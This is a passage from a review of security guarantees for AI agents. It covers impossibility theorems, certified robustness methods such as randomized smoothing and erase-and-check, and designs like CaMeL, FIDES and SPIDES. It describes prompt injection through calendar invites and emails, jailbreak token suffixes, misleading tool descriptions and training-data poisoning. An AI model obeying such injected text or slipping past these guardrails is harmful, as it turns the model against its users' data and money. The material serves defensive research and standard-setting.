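Real models accept a limited amount of text at a time, so Vassilev also proves a version for prompts of limited length. The proof repeats the earlier argument for cases in which short programs cannot output all the unacceptable prompts. In the remaining case, the statement about program length is false for every unacceptable prompt, so the checker has no true statement to confirm. With a length limit, a complete list of unacceptable prompts could exist in principle, but Vassilev points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits.

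### The policy NIST draws from the theorem

In June 2026 NIST used the theorem to argue against a "one and done" approach to AI security. It presented Vassilev's alternative, which has three parts:

- Testers search constantly for new attacks.
- Developers keep updating the guardrails to stop the attacks that testers find.
- Organisations limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

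The goal is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. The theorem does not show how close a system is to that goal, because it does not estimate how many prompts get through or how hard they are to find. Vassilev notes that the proof also does not show attackers how to find these prompts.

NIST's policy of continued testing and updating would be justified even without the theorem, because tests have repeatedly shown that attackers can adapt to fixed defences. A standard based on this policy would not require total immunity, but would assess the resources needed to attack the agent and how quickly its developer responds.

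### The finite rulebook theorem

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes programs. A gatekeeper reads each program's code and decides whether to let it run. Suppose the rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden action, such as sending money. The theorem concerns whether a finite rulebook can approve every program that obeys the rule and no program that breaks it. It assumes that:

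- Programs can express any computation and have unlimited time and memory.
- The rule judges a program only by its visible behaviour.
- Every approval rests on finite evidence that a machine can check.

The proof uses Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose the assistant submits a program that runs a calculation and sends money if the calculation ever finishes. The program is safe if and only if the calculation never ends.

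With a rulebook that approved every safe program and no unsafe one, a person could therefore confirm that any endless calculation never ends. They could also confirm that a calculation ends by running it until it stops. Doing both checks at once would always show whether a calculation ends. Turing proved that no method can always do this, so no such rulebook can exist.

A short and readable program can cause this problem. Pérez-Acle describes one that tests even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory, is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but to approve the program on checkable evidence, a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture.

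When a rule forbids an action, a gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by watching it perform the action, but no amount of watching can confirm that every safe program will stay safe. It is even harder to enforce a rule that a program's output must be the same whatever a secret contains, or that the program must eventually answer every request. For these two rules, no procedure can identify all the programs that comply or all the programs that do not.

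Adding rules does not solve the problem. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook cannot approve. The program searches for its own approval and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Approving the program would make it unsafe, so the rulebook never approves it, and the program never performs the action.

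A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until time runs out. But a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this test run on every program. An attacker can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act on the prediction, the prediction is wrong.

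Ordinary programs rarely cause this problem. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running a program for eight steps missed up to 30.2% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running it for 128 steps missed none of those that Pérez-Acle could classify. This result is only limited reassurance about security, because an attacker can design a program to wait until the test is over.

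### Whether the theorems rule out limited immunity

Neither theorem rules out limited immunity. The software around the restricted email agent checks the recipient after the model has decided to send the message, so it does not have to recognise a malicious prompt. Even if Vassilev is right that some prompt will always fool the model, the software can still reject an address outside the contact list.

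Vassilev counts approval procedures and safety interlocks as guardrails, so the paper's broad conclusion seems to cover this software too. But the proof doesn't show how a prompt could make the software accept a forbidden address. The protection depends on the software being correct. The agent must also be unable to edit the contact list or send email by another route, and any design that rules out specific actions has to close such gaps.

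Pérez-Acle's theorem may not apply to the email agent. If the agent can only choose from a short list of tools, it does not submit arbitrary programs. The theorem is much more relevant to a coding agent that can write and run its own programs. Even then, the gatekeeper does not have to predict what a program will do, because other software can block the forbidden action when the program attempts it.

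A gatekeeper can also limit approval to programs it can check. Pérez-Acle proves that this works whenever some checkable list contains every program the gatekeeper must allow and none it must refuse. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones too.

This approach can make an agent much less useful. Pérez-Acle tested simple lists on small simulated systems whose behaviour a computer could classify completely. The lists never approved a system that broke the rule against a forbidden action. But the share of permitted systems they approved fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the systems grew from three possible states to five. For the rule about keeping a secret, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

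Whether software can enforce the requirement therefore depends heavily on how the failure is worded. Software can intercept the action described in "The agent never emails an unlisted address", but "The agent never reveals anything from the tax documents" covers every route and every wording, including a hint in an email to a listed contact. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that an agent meets by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed record before it acts. Software can check for that record, but it may have no way to confirm that an agent will never leak a secret.

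## Mathematical guarantees for the model

A robustness guarantee for a model is a proof that no change from a defined set of changes to a given input alters the model's output. The impossibility theorems do not rule out such a proof, because it covers only the defined set and not every possible prompt. The guarantee therefore covers a real attack only if the attack falls inside that set.

Researchers first developed these guarantees for image classifiers. Some methods analyse the network to find out whether any change in the set could alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the exact versions of these methods at the time worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 activations (the values that artificial neurons pass on). Randomized smoothing avoids this limit because it does not analyse the network's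 internals.

### Randomized smoothing

Earlier researchers had proposed randomized smoothing, and Cohen and colleagues proved the largest guarantee it can give. The method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of an image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on all the copies.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. Use the size of the majority to calculate a radius within which no change to the image can alter that answer.

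The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the most common answer with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, the radius is:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives 2.326 for 0.99 and −2.326 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

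The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a move. Their result shows that, for any classifier, a change of length D leaves the original answer with at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − D/σ) of the votes. In the example, this minimum is 91% at a distance of 0.5, 63% at 1.0 and 50% at 1.16, where the majority is no longer guaranteed. Beyond this radius, some classifier with the same original vote shares would change its answer, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

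For an image, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker could change 100 values by about 30 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by about 9 steps each.

The guarantee has a small chance of error, because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated pA from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds for a photograph from the ImageNet collection. They accepted a 0.1% chance that the calculated radius was too large.

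Stronger noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. The best classifier for a radius of 0.5 recognised 67% of unaltered photographs and guaranteed the right answer for 49%. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%.

### Distance in a sentence

Gaussian noise has no clear definition for text because text consists of separate tokens, as Cheng, Yang and colleagues explain in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026). A pixel can be made slightly darker, but a word such as "pay" can't be changed by 3%.

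Researchers can count changed tokens instead, but the count is a poor measure of changes in meaning. Deleting "not" from an instruction is a tiny edit that ought to change what an agent does. An attacker can also add a long paragraph to an email without making the user suspicious, and a guarantee for five changed tokens would not cover that addition.

Cheng and colleagues replace noise with hiding. They show the model many versions of a prompt, each with a random selection of tokens visible, and take the majority answer. If an attacker has changed r of N tokens and each version shows k, the chance that a version contains none of the changed tokens is:

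C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. If 5 tokens in a 100-token prompt have been changed, a version that shows 10 tokens includes none of the changed ones 58% of the time, compared with only 0.2% for a version that shows 70. The guarantee therefore needs versions with so few tokens that the model may no longer be able to interpret the request.

The radii that Cheng and colleagues report are unreliable, because the condition in their theorem differs from the one in its proof. The proof requires the lead of the top answer over the runner-up to exceed twice the chance that a version contains a changed token. With 70% of the tokens visible and only one changed, the lead would have to exceed 1.4, but a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. They nevertheless report a median radius of 8 tokens at that setting.

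### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues obtained a guarantee for language models without using noise. Their method, erase-and-check, defends against jailbreaks in which the attacker adds tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer detects it as harmful.

In the simplest case, the attacker can add tokens only to the end of the prompt. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure rejects the prompt.

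Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker then adds 15 tokens to it. With d = 20, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter flags it whatever the 15 tokens are. The procedure therefore catches at least as large a share of attacked requests as the filter catches of unaltered harmful requests, and researchers can measure the filter's share without running any attacks.

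The guaranteed detection rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests when the filter was Llama 2, a general language model. It was 100% on 120 harmful requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for this task. Without the erasing step, attacks of 20 tokens got every harmful request past the DistilBERT filter. The procedure accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end.

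The method needs much more computation if the attacker can add tokens in other places. The table shows how many shortened versions the filter would have to check to protect against up to 6 added tokens.

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Input of 20 tokens | Input of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 6 | 6 |
| In one block anywhere | 105 | 2,985 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,459 | about 21 trillion |

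Kumar and colleagues report that checking a prompt for scattered tokens took an average of 0.32 seconds for up to 2 tokens, 4.59 seconds for 4 and 28.11 seconds for 6, even with the fast DistilBERT filter. Checking for a single block of up to 30 tokens took only 0.30 seconds. More checks also make the filter more likely to flag a safe prompt by mistake, and Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster for blocks than for tokens at the end of the prompt.

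A variant that needs less computation checks only a random selection of the shortened versions. When it checked 30% of them, it detected more than 90% of the attacks in the researchers' test, but it has no guarantee because it may skip the one that would reveal the attack.

Several kinds of attack lie outside the full method's guarantee:

- Harmful requests that the filter misses even without an attack, which were 8% of the total for Llama 2.
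- Additions longer than the limit.
- Any change to the wording of the original request.

Rewording is probably the most serious gap. The persuasive rewrites that Franco used against Claude models in 2026 reframed each request, so erasing a few tokens would not necessarily recover a request that the filter can detect.

The method is also poorly suited to hijacking, because it needs a filter that can classify the attacker's instruction as harmful in isolation, and many hijacking attacks involve only instructions to take ordinary actions.

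### Certificates based on measured attacks

Some later work relies partly on measurements of known attacks. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence against jailbreaks, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters are changed.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two small models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. As they changed more characters, the attack success rate declined gradually instead of dropping abruptly to zero. Their own certificate assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and they estimate ε from attack results. In one example, the fitted curve puts the success rate at about 4.4% after six changed characters, so they set k = 6 and ε = 5%.

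This assumption is more realistic, but it makes the certificate depend on the attacks used to fit the curve. An attacker who found wording that survived most character changes would produce a different curve. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted values may not hold for other attacks or models. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the random changes, an assumption that is also the main weakness of known-attack tests.

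*PROSAC* (Liu, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) defines (α, ζ)-safety for a model against one known attack with a fixed budget, which limits how far the attack can alter an input. The risk is the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. PROSAC certifies that this risk is at most α, using a test with at most a ζ chance of approving a model whose risk is higher.

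The procedure starts by assuming that the model is unsafe. Testers run the attack on a sample of inputs and calculate a p-value, which measures how likely so few successes would be if the true risk were above α. They certify the model only if the p-value is no higher than ζ. Because an attacker can adjust an attack's settings, PROSAC searches for the settings that give the highest p-value and uses that value.

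Liu and colleagues set α at 10% and ζ at 5%, and tested image classifiers on 1,000 photographs. Under their formula, a model passes if the attack succeeds on at most about 80 (8%) of them. The gap between 8% and 10% allows for sampling error, which a simple pass mark on the measured rate would ignore.

A buyer cannot infer from a certificate for one attack that a model will resist another attack, or even the same attack at a slightly larger budget. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, passed against an attack called NES at a budget of 0.16, with a p-value of 0.029, but failed at 0.17, with a p-value of 0.134. Against AutoAttack, which can use the model's internal details, it failed at a budget of only 0.026.

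PROSAC's guarantee is also weaker than that of randomized smoothing for any particular input. Smoothing gives a radius for one image and covers every change within that radius, whatever method the attacker uses. PROSAC bounds an average over many images, so a certified model can still fail every time on some of them. The bound assumes that future inputs resemble the sample, and attackers may choose inputs that do not.

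For agents, a certificate of this kind would make a known-attack standard statistically sounder, because it specifies the attack, the budget and the chance of a wrong pass. The standard would still not protect against new attacks. Liu and colleagues tested only image models, so the certificate's value for language models is unproven.

### Certificates for how agents choose tools

When an agent has access to hundreds of tools, a search program usually picks a shortlist, and the model chooses from it by reading names and descriptions. Outsiders can often publish tools in the same collection. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) note that these descriptions have no natural radius within which to certify the model, so their certificate applies to a stated way of generating misleading tools.

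In each trial, a language model adds five tools to a collection of 300 and revises them over ten rounds, taking into account the agent's last choice. The agent succeeds only if it chooses a suitable tool in every round. After 1,000 trials, Yeon and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the true success rate with 95% confidence.

Without the added tools, the four models tested chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time. The upper bound on this rate fell to about 20% when the added tools looked more official than the real ones or were near-copies that crowded them out. It was about 65% when the added tools requested more privileges than the user had.

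Part of the fall comes from requiring ten correct choices in a row, but the weakness exists even without this stricter scoring. For Llama 3.1, the upper bound fell from 81% without added tools to 50% after one round of official-looking ones.

An upper bound on an agent's success rate can certify that the agent is fragile. If the bound is 20%, the agent very probably succeeds no more than 20% of the time. A bound of 95% would not show that the agent was safe, because its true success rate could be much lower. A pass mark would need a lower bound, and even that would apply only to the chosen way of generating tools. Yeon and colleagues accept that a stronger generator could push success rates down further.

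The certificate is still useful for comparing defences. When the researchers made sure a suitable tool was always on the shortlist, the upper bound for official-looking tools rose only to 43%, so the model itself was making many of the mistakes. SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, raised the bound from 20% to 30%. The main tests used small models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the best agents of late 2026 may choose tools better.

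Outsiders can also corrupt an agent's choice of tools by tampering with the model's training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) offers guarantees for tool calls against this threat, which is separate from the threat of malicious text that an agent reads while working.

Separate guarantees against different kinds of change do not always protect an agent when the changes occur together. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that approves a transaction after reading a risk score of 0.46, labelled as a credit check. The limit is 0.60 for credit checks and 0.52 for sanctions checks. If the true score is up to 0.10 higher, it is at most 0.56 and still passes as a credit check. If only the label is wrong, 0.46 passes as a sanctions check. If both are wrong, the true score could be as high as 0.56, which exceeds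 the sanctions limit even though each guarantee was correct on its own.

Delattre and colleagues solve this by checking every possible label together with the full range of scores, which they can do because the record has few fields. They consider smoothing infeasible for a language model that judges an agent's whole transcript, because the text is too long and its meaning too unstable.

### Does certified robustness mean security?

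Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main objection is that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input that would change the model's answer, but doesn't show that the current answer is right. An attacker may already have altered the input, in which case the certificate protects the wrong answer. They also describe a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, which would always receive a certificate despite being useless.

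They also point out that a radius covers only one way of measuring change. For example, changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by one step out of 255 would be practically invisible, but it amounts to a distance of about 1.5, which exceeds the image radius of 1.16. The attack might still fail, but the guarantee does not cover it. Rotating the image may also fall outside the guarantee.

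A certificate can help an attacker, because it shows where not to search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They worry most about "security theatre", in which a company sees the word "guaranteed" and neglects its other defences.

These objections do not show that the proofs are wrong. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker can make only the changes in the defined set, the answer will stay the same. They also accept that partial protection can improve security, but they expect that overconfidence will often cancel the benefit. The paper offers no measurements to support this prediction about how companies behave. Clear labelling would address much of the concern.

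The objection about inputs that have already been attacked is also weaker for erase-and-check. Its guarantee starts from the unaltered harmful request, so the procedure catches the attacked version without having to detect the attack itself. Standard-setters could ask for guarantees that a bad input will not pass, rather than guarantees that an answer will stay the same.

Cullen and colleagues want the research to continue because they think certificates could make a tangible difference in high-stakes uses of AI. They are encouraged by differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting personal data. Its developers built shared software with checked proofs and code, and practical use drew researchers' attention to problems such as rounding errors that attackers could exploit. Cullen and colleagues hope that certified robustness will mature in the same way, with tests on more realistic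 data and better comparisons of what each method requires.

They give convincing reasons to continue the research, but not to use today's guarantees as a pass mark for agents. The guarantees for text hold only if the attacker can add or change a limited amount, and someone who writes an entire web page or email faces no such limit. Guarantees that do not depend on the model avoid this problem by restricting what the agent can do, whatever it has read.

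## Guarantees from the design of the system around the model

Some designers assume that an attacker can fool the model and build the surrounding software so that a fooled model still cannot take certain actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the underlying principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

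An email agent that can write only to a fixed contact list applies this principle crudely. More ambitious designs track where each piece of information came from, so the agent can do more without giving outsiders control.

### One email request in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. One can act but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but cannot act. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL labels the data and checks each action.

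Suppose a user asks an agent to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. The planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, but not the calendar. It writes a short program that reads today's entries, has them formatted and emails the result to John Doe.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the calendar entries and labels them with their source and the people who may read them.
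3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, formats the entries. The interpreter stores the result and carries the labels over. The planning model never sees the text.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter gives the action, its inputs and their labels to a policy, which is a short function that allows or refuses the action.

If an attacker sends the user a calendar invitation with hidden instructions to forward private files, the quarantined model may follow them. But the model has no tools, and no line of the program forwards files. The hidden text can still change the content of the email to John Doe.

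The plan gives less protection when an important input comes from untrusted text. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a plan that reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address and sends him a note about a meeting. Someone who can post in the channel could supply a different address without altering the plan. A policy can block any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source, but it would also block Bob's real address.

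*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can take only the actions in its plan, and that only trusted information shaped the plan. Untrusted text can determine which of the plan's branches the agent follows, but it cannot add a branch. The second is that every tool call must satisfy the developer's policies. If the developer writes none, CaMeL guarantees only control-flow integrity.

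The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the developer's instructions are trustworthy, that the labels and policies are correct, and that the interpreter works correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python for plans. Python's flexibility makes it hard to analyse a program before it runs, which weakens any guarantee about where information can flow.

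CaMeLoT partly addresses this objection. It converts each plan into a simplified model with a finite number of states and checks that model before any tool runs. It can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to resolve or escalate every security incident before it finishes. CaMeL's own policies apply to one action at a time, so they cannot easily express such a rule. Because the model is simplified, CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

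### How many tasks CaMeL completes

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports a test of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks (30%) when it was not under attack. SecureClaw completed 59, but a small share of attacks against it succeeded.

For comparison, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested undefended agents on the same 97 tasks. Four of their five models completed between 73% and 89% of the tasks, and the fifth, a small older model, completed 23%. An agent using CaMeL may therefore have failed more than half of the tasks that a good undefended agent can do. This estimate is rough because the two tests had different set-ups and the SecureClaw test used an adapted version of CaMeL.

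The set-up matters because CaMeL's planning model has to write code for tool results it has never seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues got reasonable results only after adding a description of each tool's output format. But other evidence also suggests that the loss in completed tasks is large. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest fall in completed tasks on four of the models.

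CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### Information-flow control in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, in which the planning model chooses one action at a time and doesn't need a complete plan in advance. The software keeps a label for everything the model has read so far. When a tool returns something less trustworthy, such as an email, the software stores it and shows the model only a variable name.

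The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model process it. It can also open the variable, but its whole context then counts as untrusted. Two basic policies use these labels:

- Consequential actions: the agent may take one only if untrusted data influenced neither the decision nor the inputs.
- Confidentiality: the agent may send information only to people who have permission to read it.

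When the agent combines sources, only people who may read every source may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Developers can relax the policy on actions, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Under this property, if the agent runs twice with different secrets but the same sequence of steps, those steps have the same publicly visible effects both times. The agent therefore never copies a secret directly into a public place.

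The property does not cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of steps. If an agent emails an accountant only when the user's balance is low, the email reveals something about the balance even if the text never mentions it. Preventing such leaks would essentially mean blocking every tool with public effects once the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. The proof also does not cover leaks through side channels such as timing. It assumes that the labels are right and that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

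The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across all 97 tasks, the undefended agent completed about 82%, the ordinary agent with policies about 41% and FIDES about 52%. FIDES therefore completed a little under two-thirds as many tasks as the undefended agent. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

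In the security test without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. When Costa and colleagues turned the policies on, no attack succeeded against either. The policies therefore provide the security, and hiding untrusted text lets the agent do more work under them.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to restrict an agent, each of which blocks a particular kind of influence:

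- Action selector: the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results, so text in those results cannot affect it.
- Plan then execute: the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. An attacker can still change the inputs to those calls.
- Map-reduce: a separate model examines each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no. In a search for invoices, a malicious file can only get itself counted as an invoice.
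- Dual LLM: a planning model handles untrusted text only through variables, and a quarantined model reads it.
- Code then execute: the planning model writes a full program, as in CaMeL.
- Context minimisation: the software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply, so that a customer can't, for example, talk a sales chatbot into offering a discount.

These guarantees require the developer to limit the agent to certain kinds of work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. The patterns are templates, so they have no single AgentDojo score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead illustrate the trade-off with ten case studies, including a booking assistant and a tool for screening CVs.

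### A formal account of access control

*Formal Guide to AIOracles* (Villa, Durak and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, borrows its method from cryptography. It defines security as a game that an attacker wins by making the system produce an unacceptable result. A rule, φ, determines whether a result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless.

If the system produces an acceptable result with probability at least p when nobody is attacking it, the attacker's advantage is:

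Adv = Pr(unacceptable result under attack) − (1 − p)

The system is secure to a level ε if no attacker with realistic computing power has an advantage above ε, where the advantage is the increase in the system's failure rate under attack. If the best attack raises the failure rate from 5% to 7%, the advantage is 2 percentage points. It is also 2 points for a much worse system that fails 40% of the time normally and 42% under attack, so a buyer would need to know the normal failure rate as well.

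Villa and colleagues then consider a pair of AI systems. One proposes a program for the agent to run, and the other checks the program and rejects it if it is harmful. They prove that if each system is secure for its own task, the pair is secure for both. The proposing system has to write programs that the checker can analyse.

The theorem lets designers work on usefulness and harmlessness separately, but it does not give them a secure checker. Villa and colleagues accept that nobody can turn φ into a working program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether an answer is useful or harmful. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this problem by enforcing much narrower rules, such as who may receive an email, which ordinary software can check. Villa and colleagues' work is purely theoretical, so it has no AgentDojo score.

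### False content and tasks that depend on it

An attacker can do harm without making an agent break any rule. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an agent summarises three emails and sends the summary to a coworker. One of the emails could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The agent would then send an empty message to the right person, which FIDES can permit. A stricter policy could require the message's content to be trusted, but the agent could then never forward a summary of outside emails.

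AgentDojo's checks counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, but Costa and colleagues removed them after inspecting the runs by hand, which reduced the count to zero. Across all the agents, they removed cases in which a policy had blocked the action, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had changed only some text. The zero is correct for the consequences the policies forbid, but a standard that also counted misleading text as a failure might give a different result.

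Paying a bill from a file is harder to protect than sending a schedule, because an attacker who can edit the file can change the payee without adding an action to the plan. A policy that allows payments based on the file lets the attacker redirect the money, while one that blocks them also stops the agent from paying genuine bills. FIDES blocks many of AgentDojo's banking tasks by design, because its labels can't show whether a bill is genuine.

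In other tasks, even the choice of action depends on what the agent reads. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list. In their tests, AgentDojo's standard attack on an undefended agent based on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases involving such open-ended tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more specific kinds of task.

Three defences that restrict the agent's actions kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of task. Two of these defences did so on many of the open-ended tasks by permitting only tools that read data. This stops an attacker from changing anything, but also stops the agent from making changes that a to-do list legitimately requires.

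Costa and colleagues estimate that about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a plan that depends on untrusted data. The proportion may be higher in real use. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on more open-ended tasks and found much larger losses in usefulness than on AgentDojo. The best defence, a model trained to resist injections, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but 53.4% on AgentDyn. An agent's AgentDojo score may therefore overstate how useful it will be under strict rules.

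FIDES offers a compromise, although the tested version did not include it. The planning model can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether any email contains a meeting request, and receive only the answer. A one-word answer is too short to contain hidden instructions, so a policy could let the agent act on it. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, which is a minor problem for a calendar entry but a serious one if the answer determines whether the agent approves a payment.

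### Badly written policies

A system can perfectly enforce a bad policy. Ma and colleagues note that CaMeL protects against reworded attacks only when its policies are correctly specified. If a developer forgets to restrict the file-sharing tool, for example, attackers can still exploit it.

Villa and colleagues review two designs that show how hard it is to write policies. One of them, Progent, lets developers list the tools an agent may use and the conditions for using them. Villa and colleagues consider writing these rules by hand error-prone. Progent can also have a language model update the rules during a task, but malicious text in a tool's output might cause the model to loosen them.

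Conseca has a language model write a new policy for each request, using only trusted information. However, it checks each action separately, so a fooled planner might achieve a harmful goal through actions that each look harmless. Both designs reduce the work of writing policies by relying on a model's judgement, which brings back some of the uncertainty they were meant to remove.

### Browsers and users who approve everything

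Browsers are hard to protect because a single web page can mix the site's own content, strangers' comments and private data, and a click might open a link or delete an account. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to browsers by having website operators label the parts of each page. The labels show which parts the operator vouches for and who may read each part. The user keeps a list of trusted sites, and the software treats everything from other sites as untrusted.

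SPIDES guarantees that untrusted content can't influence an action that might use the user's account unless the user approves. It also guarantees that private data won't reach an unauthorised site unless the user approves the transfer or the agent decided on it without influence from untrusted content.

The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 simulated websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that the attacker could choose a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted content, instead of looking for text that would fool it. This is a good test of such a design because the result doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. No attack succeeded with any of the five models. Against SOPGuard, a defence that asks for approval when data moves between sites, 53% to 73% of attacks succeeded.

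SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and with two of the models it did better than the undefended agent. But the tests assumed an ideal user who could always tell safe requests from dangerous ones. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. A person who delegated 20 tasks a day to SPIDES would get about 37 requests.

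The guarantee is almost worthless if the user approves everything, because the software asks for approval exactly when an action breaks a policy. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes that try to reduce careless approvals by asking only when a decision matters and showing where untrusted data came from. A standard could instead forbid the most harmful actions even with the user's approval.

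The guarantee also depends on the labels. If a user trusts a malicious site, its operator can label an attack as trustworthy. If the user leaves out a site where they have an account, SPIDES treats their private data there as public. And because its labels mostly identify sites rather than people, it may miss a leak from one user of a site to another. Website operators would also have to add and maintain the labels.

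### Computer use and teams of agents

An agent that operates a whole computer usually looks at the screen before each step, which would expose CaMeL's planning model to untrusted content. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes a program in advance, with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. A quarantined model looks at the screen, and its answers determine which branch runs. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

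Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models. This figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. Of 109 tasks that an undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do, the protected agent completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 (28%) on a single attempt. The loss is therefore much larger for a user who needs the task done correctly the first time.

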